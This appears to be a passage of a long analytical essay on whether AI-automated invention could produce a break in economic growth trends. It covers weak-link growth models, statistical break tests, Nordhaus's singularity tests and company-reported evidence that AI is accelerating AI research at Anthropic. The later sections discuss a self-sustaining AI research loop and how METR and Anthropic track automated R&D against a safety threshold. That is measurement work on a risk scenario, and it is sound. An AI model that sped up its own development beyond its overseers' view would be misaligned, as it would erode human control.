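In the earlier software loop, with λ at 1 and β at 0.5, each doubling of technology doubled the number of AI researchers and raised the growth rate by 41 percent. If the number of researchers still doubles each time but the number who can usefully work together rises by only 68 percent, the growth rate rises by 19 percent. If the number who can usefully work together rises by only 41 percent, the growth rate doesn't rise.

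AI systems are easier to coordinate than human researchers, so switching to them might raise the limit a lot all at once. But copies of one system tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He also points out that AI could speed up research without adding researchers, for instance by developing better judgement about which experiments to run.

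Nobody has measured how fast the limit rises. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and a fixed amount of time, to see when extra agents stop helping. Until someone does this, past rates of software progress cannot show whether a loop would explode, because they come from a period when there were too few researchers for the limit to matter much. Erdil and Besiroglu's argument about research and most later estimates of self-sustaining acceleration have this gap.

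### Diffusion and regulation

Even if research speeds up, firms still have to use the results. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity overtook steam as the main source of mechanical power in the United States only in 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*. Electricity's largest effects on productivity took about 40 years to appear. The microprocessor came out in 1971, yet manufacturers sold only 20 million personal computers in 1990.

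Slow adoption delays the gains and spreads them out, but does not reduce their eventual size. The 100-fold increase in output in Erdil and Besiroglu's example would add about 10 percent a year to output if it took 50 years, and a little under 5 percent if it took 100. A longer period makes the increase look less like an explosion, but even 5 percent a year for a century would be a clear change from 2 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that they cannot rule out long delays. Forecasts for the first decade are much smaller. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who changed some of his assumptions and got 0.7 points.

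Governments could deliberately slow growth by restricting the largest training runs, requiring human supervision of AI in courtrooms and hospitals, or using copyright law to limit training data. Erdil and Besiroglu judged it "unlikely" that regulation would block explosive growth. Training gets cheaper as software and chips improve, so restrictions become harder to enforce. Countries also have strong military and economic reasons to break any agreement. Erdil and Besiroglu expected control of AI to resemble nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it.

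Their historical example is Britain's attempt to keep the technology of the Industrial Revolution to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s, Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers got both out, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. But Britain was trying to stop foreigners from using a technology that it used freely at home. The example is therefore weak evidence about whether a country can limit what its own hospitals and courts do, which governments routinely do.

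Modest rules also look more powerful in weak-link models published since 2023 than they did then. A government could hold back growth without stopping AI development by requiring a person for tasks that the rest of the economy cannot do without. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if the law permanently reserved an essential 3 percent of tasks for people, growth would end up near 0.5 percent a year, just as if machines were incapable of doing them. Local or temporary rules would delay acceleration. Rules could prevent it from continuing only if they lasted for decades and covered almost every large economy, because a country without them could grow much faster and export the results.

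### Energy, materials and demand

Machines that could do every human task would still need energy, metals and land. Conversable Economist points out that AI will not create more land or natural resources. Bayesian Investor expects human labour to stop being a bottleneck by about 2030 and thinks energy will be one of the next.

The weak-link formula gives a rough estimate of how far output could rise before a scarce input limits it. Suppose energy accounts for 5 percent of all costs and its supply stays fixed while everything else becomes unlimited. Output could then rise 20-fold if σ is 0.5, but only about twofold if σ is 0.2. At 30 percent growth a year, the first rise would take more than 11 years and the second less than three. After that, output would grow only as fast as people and machines expanded the energy supply or learned to use less energy.

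In practice the supply would not stay fixed. Sunlight delivers thousands of times as much energy to the Earth as people use, so the near-term difficulty is the time it takes to build power stations, transmission lines and mines, which would mostly delay growth. The physical limit is further off, but fast growth would reach it surprisingly soon, since output growing at 30 percent a year increases about a thousandfold in 26 years. Erdil and Besiroglu complained that people who raise physical limits rarely say how much growth those limits would still allow. They still listed land, energy and capital among the reasons not to be confident of explosive growth, and put the chance of widespread automation followed by such growth this century at about even. Later work has started to connect these constraints. *GATE* (2025), for example, presents a model that links computing power, algorithms and automation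 to the whole economy and lets users change the assumptions.

Growth also needs buyers, and adding AI workers does not add human customers. If output per person rises 100-fold, people must on average consume or invest 100 times as much. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that in most countries, raising everyone to the living standard of the richest people would multiply GDP many times without any new technology. This is right about houses and cars, but it works less well for things the rich buy because they are scarce, such as homes in the best locations or the full-time attention of other people.

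People may also prefer some services because a person provides them. Jones mentions art, music and sport. Erdil and Besiroglu suspected that this objection underestimates AI that could do nearly anything a person can, and they are probably right about most goods, since few customers care who or what assembled their washing machine. But even an uncommon preference can matter. If automated goods become almost free, the human services that people still want take up a growing share of spending, and measured growth slows toward the rate at which those services improve. Like a legal requirement to employ people, a strong and lasting preference for them could eventually end the acceleration, even if machines could do the work.

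## What would count as a genuine break in the trend or the wave?

Weak links, slow experiments and slow adoption could each allow several years of faster growth before holding it back. A few such years would be weak evidence of a trend break, because a temporary boom can start the same way as a permanent acceleration.

### Five possible outcomes

Suppose growth in output per person rises from 2 to 4 percent a year for five years. The table lists five hypothetical paths that output could take after that, starting with the smallest departure from the old trend.

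| Outcome | Growth in years 1–5 (percent a year) | Years 6–10 | Years 11–20 | Output after 20 years, compared with the old path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary boom | 4 | 0 | 2 | the same |
| Level shift | 4 | 2 | 2 | 10 percent higher |
| Higher steady rate | 4 | 4 | 4 | 47 percent higher |
| Superexponential growth | 4 | 6 | 9 | 2.6 times as high |
| Explosive growth | 4 | 30 | 30 | 42 times as high |

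In a temporary boom, output rises above its old trend line on a logarithmic chart and then returns to it. A rush to build data centers could cause such a boom, because construction counts toward GDP whether or not the buildings prove useful. If output is still well above the old trend line many years after the rush ends, the boom was more than temporary.

After a level shift, output stays above the old trend line by a constant percentage. A gap that closed or kept growing would refute a claimed level shift.

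The mildest outcome that counts as a trend break is a steady growth rate higher than the old one. Output would then pull away from the old trend line by about the same percentage every year. A return to 2 percent growth would refute the claim, even if output never fell back to that line. To rule out the fast phase of a long wave, the faster growth should either last much longer than 25 years or be too fast for an ordinary upswing. In the upswing from 1950 to 1973, American GDP per person grew by 2.5 percent a year. Twenty-five years at 4 percent would be hard to explain as another upswing, unless the economy had just been through a depression.

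Superexponential growth curves upward on a logarithmic chart. A single rise in the growth rate from 2 to 4 percent is not enough to show this, since the rate could then stay at 4 percent. The rate has to rise repeatedly, and the claim that growth is superexponential fails once the rate levels off.

Explosive growth depends only on speed, so a steady 30 percent a year would qualify. Erdil and Besiroglu define it exactly, as world output in some year exceeding 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes recoveries. If a disaster cut output from 100 to 70 and it rebounded to 95 the next year, growth would be 36 percent, but output would still be below its old peak. The definition makes explosive growth the easiest of the five outcomes to check in any given year, but nobody can refute a forecast that it will happen by 2100 before 2100.

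### Tests for a break

Statistical tests for a break in growth ask whether two averages describe the figures much better than one. The simplest is the Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow, which requires a date chosen in advance. It has three steps:

1. Calculate average growth over the whole period. Square the difference between each year's growth and this average, and add up the squares. Call the total S.
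2. Split the years at the chosen date and do the same for each part, using its own average. Call the totals S₁ and S₂.
3. Calculate F = (S − S₁ − S₂) / ((S₁ + S₂)/(n − 2)), where n is the number of years.

Two averages always fit at least as well as one, so the test depends on the size of the improvement. With several decades of data, F would exceed roughly 4 by chance alone only 5 percent of the time. If growth averages 2 percent for 40 years and 3.5 percent for the next 16, with a standard deviation of 2 points within each period, F is about 6.4, which is good evidence of a break.

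A statistically significant break in growth at a particular date is good evidence only if the economist chose the date without looking at the growth figures. Someone who tests every date is likely to find an impressive break by luck. With 20 unrelated dates and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm at each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent (1 − 0.95^20). Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real chance is lower, but it is still far above 5 percent.

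The Quandt–Andrews test corrects for having searched for the break date. Richard Quandt proposed calculating F for every possible date and keeping the largest value, and Donald Andrews worked out how large that value must be. For a search over the middle 70 percent of the years, the threshold rises from about 4 to almost 9. An F of 6.4 passes the lower threshold, but it is not significant if it is the largest value from such a search. The change in growth must be about three standard errors from zero instead of two. In *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, Hansen (2001) lists three major innovations of the previous fifteen years: tests for a break at an unknown date, methods for estimating the date, and methods for telling permanent shocks from a broken trend line.

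The test leaves out the years at each end because an average of only a few years is mostly noise. If it leaves out 15 percent at each end of an 80-year series, it cannot find a break in the latest 12 years. A negative result today would therefore be no evidence against a break that began with recent AI systems.

Growth could also change more than once. A temporary boom, for example, has one break at the start and another at the end, and a test for a single break may miss both. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed a method that allows several:

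1. Set a minimum number of years between breaks.
2. Find the date that gives the best fit with one break, then the best pair of dates with two breaks, and so on.
3. Accept an extra break only if it improves the fit by more than a search for another date would usually do by chance.

*Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) reviews these methods. If automation spreads task by task, even a model with several breaks may describe it badly. *Structural Breaks* (Hansen, 2012) lists continuous change separately from single and multiple breaks, and gradual automation would probably look more like continuous change. A test built for sudden breaks might still detect it, but the estimated date would not mean much.

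### How many years of data would it take?

Some simple arithmetic shows why small breaks are so hard to see. Suppose we know that the old growth rate was 2 percent, and that yearly growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of 2 points, independently from one year to the next. The standard error of average growth over n years is then 2/√n. For a rise of Δ points to equal two standard errors, we need

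Δ = 4/√n, which gives n = (4/Δ)²

| New growth rate (percent a year) | Years until the rise equals two standard errors | Years for an 80 percent chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 64 | 129 |
| 3 | 16 | 32 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | one annual reading | one annual reading |

The last column accounts for random variation, which can hide a real rise. If growth has risen to 3 percent, the measured average after 16 years will still fall short of the two-standard-error threshold about half the time. Doubling the wait raises the chance of passing it to 80 percent.

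The 16-year wait grows to about 24 years if we have to estimate the old rate from 50 years of figures instead of knowing it. If we know the old rate but have to search for the date of the break, requiring three standard errors instead of two raises the wait from 16 years to 36.

Growth rates are also often correlated from year to year, because booms and slumps last longer than a year. A second good year in the same boom therefore adds less information than a good year ten years later. If the correlation between neighbouring years is ρ and fades steadily, it multiplies the wait by about (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). With ρ at 0.3, 16 years becomes about 30. Recoveries have the opposite effect, because if a bad year usually leads to an unusually good one, the two partly cancel out and the average becomes more precise.

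Growth of 2.5 percent could thus last longer than a whole long wave before the evidence was clear, while growth of 10 percent would stand out at once. Someone who expects a small trend break from automated invention can't expect GDP figures to confirm it soon, but ten years of figures can refute a forecast of 30 percent growth within that time.

### How long past breaks took to recognise

American productivity growth slowed in the early 1970s and sped up in the mid-1990s. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, collected the forecasts that economists published at the time. In 1970 the Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the president, put long-run growth in output per hour at 2.8 percent a year. It lowered this forecast to 2.4 percent in 1974, 2.1 percent in 1977 and 1.5 percent in 1979. Economists took about five years to recognize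 the full size of the slowdown.

The simple formula would have given a similar result. Edge and colleagues report that the standard deviation of yearly productivity growth was about equal to the size of the shifts, so a shift would reach two standard errors after about four years.

The speed-up also took about five years to recognize. The table shows forecasts made at the start of each year for long-run growth in output per hour, in percent a year.

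| Forecaster | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

Two years after growth had picked up, none of the three forecasts had risen, and two were lower than in 1995. They jumped in 2000. The economist Robert Gordon was still raising his estimate in 2003, to 2.5 percent, but the faster growth did not last much longer. Output per hour has grown only about 1.6 percent a year on average since 2007, so what had looked like a lasting increase in the growth rate was closer to a one-time rise in the level of output per hour.

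Edge and colleagues found that the forecasts closely matched what they would have been if forecasters had changed their estimate each year by 11.5 percent of the difference between actual growth and their previous estimate. If growth rose permanently from 2 to 3 percent, an estimate revised this way would take almost six years to move halfway and about 19 years to move nine tenths of the way. Forecasters could react faster, but they would then mistake ordinary good years for breaks more often.

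Even several decades of data did not fully settle whether the trend had broken. Edge and colleagues tested figures for output per hour from 1948 to 2003 for a single break at an unknown date. If there had been no break, the probability of a result at least as strong as theirs would have been about 10 percent for output per hour outside farming and about 1 percent with farming included. The strength of the evidence depended on whether the figures included farms, which should not affect conclusions about a national trend.

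Governments also revise the data for years afterwards, and estimates of the trend can change even when the data barely do. Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025) report in *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth* that the Congressional Budget Office first estimated underlying growth in total factor productivity for 2010 at 1.2 percent, later lowered this to 0.6 percent, and in 2021 raised it to 3.0 percent. The official figure for actual growth in 2010 stayed near 3.0 percent throughout. The agency had changed its view of how much of that growth was a recovery from the recession. Goto and colleagues find that later growth figures alter estimates of the trend more than corrections to old figures do, so better statistics would only partly solve the problem.

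*Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* describes similar trouble in Canada, where conclusions about a slowdown after 1990 changed considerably from year to year. Antolin-Diaz, Drechsel and Petrella are more optimistic in *Following the Trend*. Their model combines many economic series and lets both long-run growth and the size of business cycles change, and they report that it can detect shifts promptly and reliably. Using more series helps separate a boom from a change in the trend, but each extra series adds less information if the same boom affects all of them.

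### The choice of baseline

A break is a departure from what growth would otherwise have been. Economists normally assume that growth would have continued at a constant percentage rate. Philippon argues that productivity rises by equal amounts rather than equal percentages, so he would measure a break against a very different trend.

He sets American total factor productivity at 1 in 1947 and finds that it has since risen by about 0.0245 a year. That was growth of 2.45 percent at first, but by the time productivity had doubled, about 40 years later, the same gain was only about 1.2 percent. On this baseline there was no productivity slowdown in the United States, because the percentage was bound to fall. (Income per person can still rise by growing amounts, because higher productivity also leads firms to invest more.)

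Philippon compared constant-percentage and constant-amount growth by fitting both patterns to the figures for 1947–1983 and extending them to 2019. Both fitted the first period about equally well, but the constant-percentage forecast was much too high, while the constant-amount forecast was close. Across 23 countries, the constant-percentage model's ten-year forecast errors were 30 to 60 percent larger than the constant-amount model's.

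The choice of baseline could decide whether economists see a break at all. If American productivity gained 0.0245 a year, it would have reached about 2.91 by 2025, and another gain of the same size would be growth of 0.84 percent. If automated invention instead kept productivity growing at 1.3 percent a year for the next 20 years, an economist who expects constant percentage growth might see nothing unusual. On Philippon's baseline, that steady growth would be a break, because the yearly gain would be more than 50 percent larger than usual from the first year and productivity would end up about 11 percent above its expected level.

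Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, test the two patterns more formally. (This is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board, not Charles Jones of Stanford.) They start in 1890 with a strong presumption in favor of constant percentage growth and update it as each forecast succeeds or fails. The data up to 1960 don't settle the question, partly because the yearly gain rose around 1930. By 2022, the probability of the constant-amount model is close to 1.

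They also estimate how long it takes to tell growth by a constant percentage from growth by a constant amount. If growth starts at 2 percent a year, productivity after t years is e^(0.02t) times its starting level in the first case and 1 + 0.02t times in the second. With random errors of 1 percent in the productivity figures, the two forecasts are two standard deviations apart after about ten years. The real wait is longer, because the calculation assumes that economists know the starting rate exactly.

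The result is impressive for forecasts over a decade or two, but less so as a general law of growth. Philippon's series includes gains from a better-educated workforce, and when he removes them, even the constant-amount model shows some slowdown in later years. A comment in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear* relays another objection, that constant percentages fit better over longer periods if both models treat random errors the same way. Callum Jones and colleagues accept that their test cannot rule out a gentle upward curve in productivity. In their version for the National Bureau of Economic Research, they state the strong finding only for the United States and call the figures for other countries consistent with it. The safest course is to check any claimed break against both baselines.

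### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

GDP reacts late, so earlier signs of an acceleration would be useful. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed six. He defined the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20 percent a year, well below the infinite growth in the mathematical models. In his theory, computers and software become so cheap, and replace workers so easily, that they eventually do most of the economy's work.

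| Test | Why it would signal acceleration | Original verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Can capital easily replace labour (an elasticity of substitution above 1)? | A shortage of workers would no longer limit output | Ambiguous |
| Is productivity growth speeding up? | This is the acceleration itself | No |
| Is capital's share of income rising? | Machines would be taking over more of production | Yes, but about 100 years from the singularity |
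| Is the amount of capital per unit of output rising ever faster? | Cheap machines would be piling up faster than output | No |
| Are computers and software a rising share of capital? | They must come to dominate before they can drive growth | Yes, but more than 100 years away |
| Is productivity accelerating outside information technology? | Computers might be improving more than statistics show | No |

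Several of these tests depend on spending rather than on computer performance. If the price of computing falls by 30 percent, firms must buy about 43 percent more of it to keep spending the same amount. Computing's share of spending rises only if they buy more than that. This is why the enormous increase in computing speed did not by itself impress Nordhaus.

The two positive results were weak. In his numerical example, growth begins to accelerate only when capital's share of income passes 80 percent, which would take about a century at past rates. His projection for computers and software used growth from 1960 to 2012, and his check on other industries ended in 2014. His conclusion that the singularity was "not near" is therefore a judgement about the economy before today's AI systems.

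The projections would also have been unreliable with newer data. If growth is superexponential, an early straight extrapolation will put the date far too late. The share tests are also limited because they test for only one route to acceleration. In the weak-link models, firms can automate new tasks quickly enough to speed up growth while capital's share of income stays the same. A stable share would therefore count against Nordhaus's theory without ruling out the weak-link one. Faster productivity growth across many industries is the best of his tests because every route to a trend break in income must eventually produce it, although it gives the least warning.

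### What would break the long wave?

A wave can continue around a higher average, so anyone looking for a change in the wave must first remove any change in the average. Three changes would then count as a break.

One sign of a break in the wave would be a missing downswing, in which a slow phase is due but growth does not slow. If an upswing starts today and lasts the normal 25 years, nobody can tell before it ends whether the downswing is missing. If slow phases are usually 1 percentage point slower than fast ones and yearly growth has a standard deviation of 2 points, it then takes another 16 years to rule out a normal slow phase at two standard errors, for a total of 41 years. Upswings also vary in length. The two complete ones in Korotayev and Tsirel's list lasted 19 and 27 years. Allowing for a late start to the downswing brings the wait close to 50 years.

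Even this assumes that we know the fast phase's average exactly. If we had to estimate it from that phase's 25 years of figures, we would need about 44 more years, much longer than the slow phase is supposed to last. World output may vary less from year to year than one country's output, which would shorten the wait. However, the latest two phases in Korotayev and Tsirel's list differ by only 0.4 points, which would lengthen it.

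The wave could also continue with a different period. Confirming that waves now last 30 years would take at least one complete wave, and preferably two, since a single short wave could be an accident. Supporters already accept anything from 45 to 60 years, and Hecht's estimates for individual series ranged from 39 to 61. Longer waves would take even more time to detect, because an 80-year wave would look much like a normal wave with a late turning point for the first few decades.

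The third possibility is lost synchrony, meaning that countries or industries no longer speed up and slow down together. Automated invention might cause this if some countries adopted it decades before others. This change might show up sooner than the others because many countries can provide evidence at the same time. But it would be a break only if economies had moved together before, and Solomou found no common cycle even in the older data. A financial crisis could also make unrelated economies slow down together for a few years, which could be mistaken for synchrony.

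For all three, supporters of the long-wave theory would have to publish when they expect each phase before the growth figures are available. Otherwise they could explain a missing downswing by moving the date of the upswing, and critics could call every late turning point a break.

### What GDP misses

All of these tests depend on figures that measure output reasonably well, and automated invention could make output harder to measure. GDP mostly values goods at the prices people pay. Suppose a free AI tutor replaces lessons that cost a family $1,000 a year. The family is better off, because it still has the tutoring and can spend the $1,000 on something else. But if statisticians treat the free tutor as a new product instead of a price cut, much of that gain won't appear in GDP.

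Changes in quality cause similar problems. If a new phone costs the same as the old one but works twice as well, statisticians must judge how much of the improvement to count as growth. Nordhaus accepts that official figures understate growth in several industries, including mobile phones, but argues that this matters mainly for consumer products. If a bakery's computers were improving faster than the figures showed, the bakery would produce more from its measured inputs, so the missing improvement would appear as higher productivity in baking. His test of other industries is based on this reasoning.

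A break in growth still shows up in official figures if their error stays constant. If they always understate growth by half a point, a rise from 2 to 3 percent appears as a rise from 1.5 to 2.5 percent, and a break test gives the same result. To hide the rise completely, the error would have to grow by a full point at the same time. This could happen if AI quickly creates many free or greatly improved products. For example, if products that make up 5 percent of spending improved by 20 percent a year and statisticians counted none of the improvement, measured growth would be about 1 point too low.

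When firms adopt a new technology, they spend years retraining staff and redesigning their work. GDP counts little of this effort as investment, so measured productivity is too low while firms are making the changes and too high later, when the results arrive. This pattern, called the productivity J-curve, could also hide the start of a break and then exaggerate it a few years later.

Erdil and Besiroglu judge explosive growth by measured output, provided the statistics are at least as good as those in today's leading economies. Statisticians would have to include new products promptly and update their surveys often. This matters more as growth speeds up. At 30 percent a year, output increases almost fourfold in five years, and a survey of what people buy could be badly out of date before anyone had finished analysing it.

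## Do measurements so far show a break?

Automated invention could break the growth trend only if AI systems became more capable, their abilities sped up research, and that research raised output. By early December 2026, measured AI progress had sped up, and AI had probably begun to speed up research in at least one company. American output was also growing well, but a few good years are too few to show a break in the trend.

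### AI capability

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best model's score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, also began to grow about 40 percent faster in October 2024. Epoch AI observes that both changes roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

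A point on this index has no obvious meaning, but Cunningham and colleagues provide a rough conversion to training computation. In Epoch's data, a model trained with about 2.7 times as much computation scores about 6.5 points higher. At that rate, gaining 8 points a year is like multiplying the computation by 3.4 every year, and gaining 15 is like multiplying it by 10, although part of the gain comes from better algorithms.

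Progress seems to have sped up once, to a higher steady rate, rather than kept accelerating. Epoch AI fitted several curves, including a hyperbola (which reaches infinity at a finite date), to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the measures had sped up, and two straight lines fitted those three best. Epoch AI also reports that the top score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning.

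Measured capability therefore shows a break, but it is less certain that underlying ability sped up by the same amount. Epoch warns that its scores from before 2023, which help set the old rate, are highly uncertain. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the distances between scores depend on modelling assumptions, as they do with IQ. It also suggests that a shared measurement problem could explain why the index and the time horizon sped up in the same year.

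### Faster progress at Anthropic

Developers use their newest models internally for months before releasing them, so public scores can miss recent changes. The best evidence about unreleased models is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks with internal data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and held about fifteen interviews.

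The main estimate, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on its own version of Epoch's index, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR's overall judgement was about 2, but it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

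The result depends heavily on models that nobody outside the company can test. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi concedes that results from the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. On the simplest reading, without AI's help Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before. But other researchers cannot check this estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that criticism in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the missing details were commercially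 sensitive and would help other companies speed up.

A break in the pace of research at Anthropic is probable, though it rests on one year of data from one company.

### How the companies measure automated research

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In its public report in August, the company said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

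Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold for doubled progress, but the announcement was partly a forecast. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based its decision on the models it expected to build and on its overall rate of progress. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold.

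Anthropic has also published several narrower measures, which Cunningham and colleagues collect. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In the company's comparison of choices made during AI research, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025. In a survey, staff said this model made them about four times as productive. Staff using the newest internal model later told METR they were about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months before with Mythos 5.

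In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI models to write code had grown 100-fold in six months. But it didn't give the starting share, and a rise from 0.01 to 1 percent would matter much less than one from 0.5 to 50 percent. The figure also measures an input to research, not the number of useful discoveries that resulted. OpenAI says it aims to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and AI safety by March 2028.

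All of these figures come from the companies or their employees. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's earlier use of a staff survey because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people have difficulty judging their own productivity. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed that it had made them about 20 percent faster. AI tools have improved greatly since then, so the trial is poor evidence about current productivity, but it is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

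The figures also measure different things. If researchers really were 12 times as productive while models improved only twice as fast, most of the extra work would be wasted or waiting for something else, such as computing power for experiments. More likely, both explanations apply and people also overestimate their gains.

AI still does only part of the research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, companies report that their models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but solve few of the complex debugging problems. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI cannot yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to soon.

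Amodei also announced delays that will make future measurements harder to interpret. Anthropic moved the start of its next large training run from November to January, and it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. The internal models that METR studied finished training a month or two apart, so a two-week wait would be a noticeable part of the time between models. If Anthropic's progress slows in 2027, the cause could be these delays, diminishing returns, or both.

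### Is the feedback loop self-sustaining?

The pace of AI progress can double without becoming self-sustaining. Anthropic's models improved faster while the company was adding staff and computing hardware. Self-sustaining acceleration would require AI to speed up its own progress even if those inputs stopped growing.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues put rough numbers into their condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

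(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithms) > 1

They calculate the return to research by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort, both in logarithms. Each has roughly tripled every year, so the return is 1. The last term is the same 6.5 as in the conversion above, because doubling algorithmic efficiency should help as much as doubling training computation. The condition then becomes 1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x must exceed about 0.15. Each extra point on Epoch's index would have to make AI research about 15 percent more productive.

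To estimate the actual value, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's first coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from the start of that period found no clear productivity gain from AI. If AI now makes researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff claimed in the survey, productivity rose by an average of 9 percent per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). An average of 15 percent would have required researchers to become more than nine times as productive.

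The authors think even 9 percent is too high, because people overestimate their gains and because salaries are only part of the cost of research. In one estimate they cite, researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing AI models. If AI quadrupled only that part of research effort, total effort would rise by about 59 percent (4^(1/3) ≈ 1.59), or 3 percent a point.

On the other hand, the value is probably rising. The average covers a period that began with almost no benefit, so the latest models must have contributed more than the average. According to the paper, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. METR's later figures also suggest a rise. Reported productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model, which would meet the 15 percent threshold if the newer model scored less than about five points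 higher. Those scores are not public, and the productivity figures come from informal polls, so this evidence justifies little more than further measurement.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and the result depends on which one is used. The table assumes throughout that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly growth of algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain needed per index point (percent) |
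|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18 |
| 3-fold (the authors' choice) | 15 |
| 3.5-fold | 13 |
| 10-fold | 7 |

With tenfold growth, the rough estimate of 9 percent would already exceed the threshold. But if algorithmic efficiency tripled while research effort grew fivefold a year, the threshold would rise to about 23 percent. OpenAI's growing use of AI in research suggests that effort may be growing faster than before.

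Self-sustaining acceleration is thus not yet detectable. The authors' best guess is that it has not begun, but they do not rule it out for the near future. Cunningham works at METR, so the paper and METR's assessment of Anthropic are not fully independent.

### Narrow and broad capability

Even a self-sustaining acceleration in AI research might leave GDP almost unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues explain that such an acceleration requires only narrow capability, the ability to improve AI algorithms, and not broad capability, the ability to do the varied work that makes up the economy.

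Suppose the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises broad capability by 10 percent, the second by 5 percent, the third by 2.5 percent and so on. Broad capability would never rise more than about 21 percent above its starting level, however fast the doublings came. This could happen if algorithms improved quickly but developers lacked good training data for messier kinds of work.

The authors expect the fastest progress where a computer can easily check the answer, as in programming, mathematics and games. METR's finding of doubled progress also applies to well-specified tasks. Managing a hospital or negotiating a contract has no such automatic check. Progress could still spread to these jobs, for instance if a narrow system discovered algorithms that let later models learn from only a few examples.

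The AI research loop could also produce a short spurt. Suppose training a model takes two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computing needs to zero, training would still need half as much computing power as before, so efficiency could at most double. Likewise, a process already running at 50 percent of its maximum efficiency can double it only once more.

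Hardware could impose another limit. Most measured progress in algorithms has come from methods that work best in very large training runs. If that continues, better algorithms will add little until companies have built enough hardware to use them. A more hopeful explanation for this pattern is that researchers may have looked for such methods because they expected computing power to keep growing.

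This distinction makes AI test scores a poor early sign of a trend break in income. It also goes further than the weak-link argument, in which AI gets better at many tasks but others hold back output, because it means AI may not get much better at most economic tasks.

### GDP and productivity

The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) puts American growth at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second. Output actually grew about 1.1 percent over the three months, and the annual rate is how much it would grow if that pace lasted a full year. Total income, an independent measure of the same activity, grew at an annual rate of 4.4 percent.

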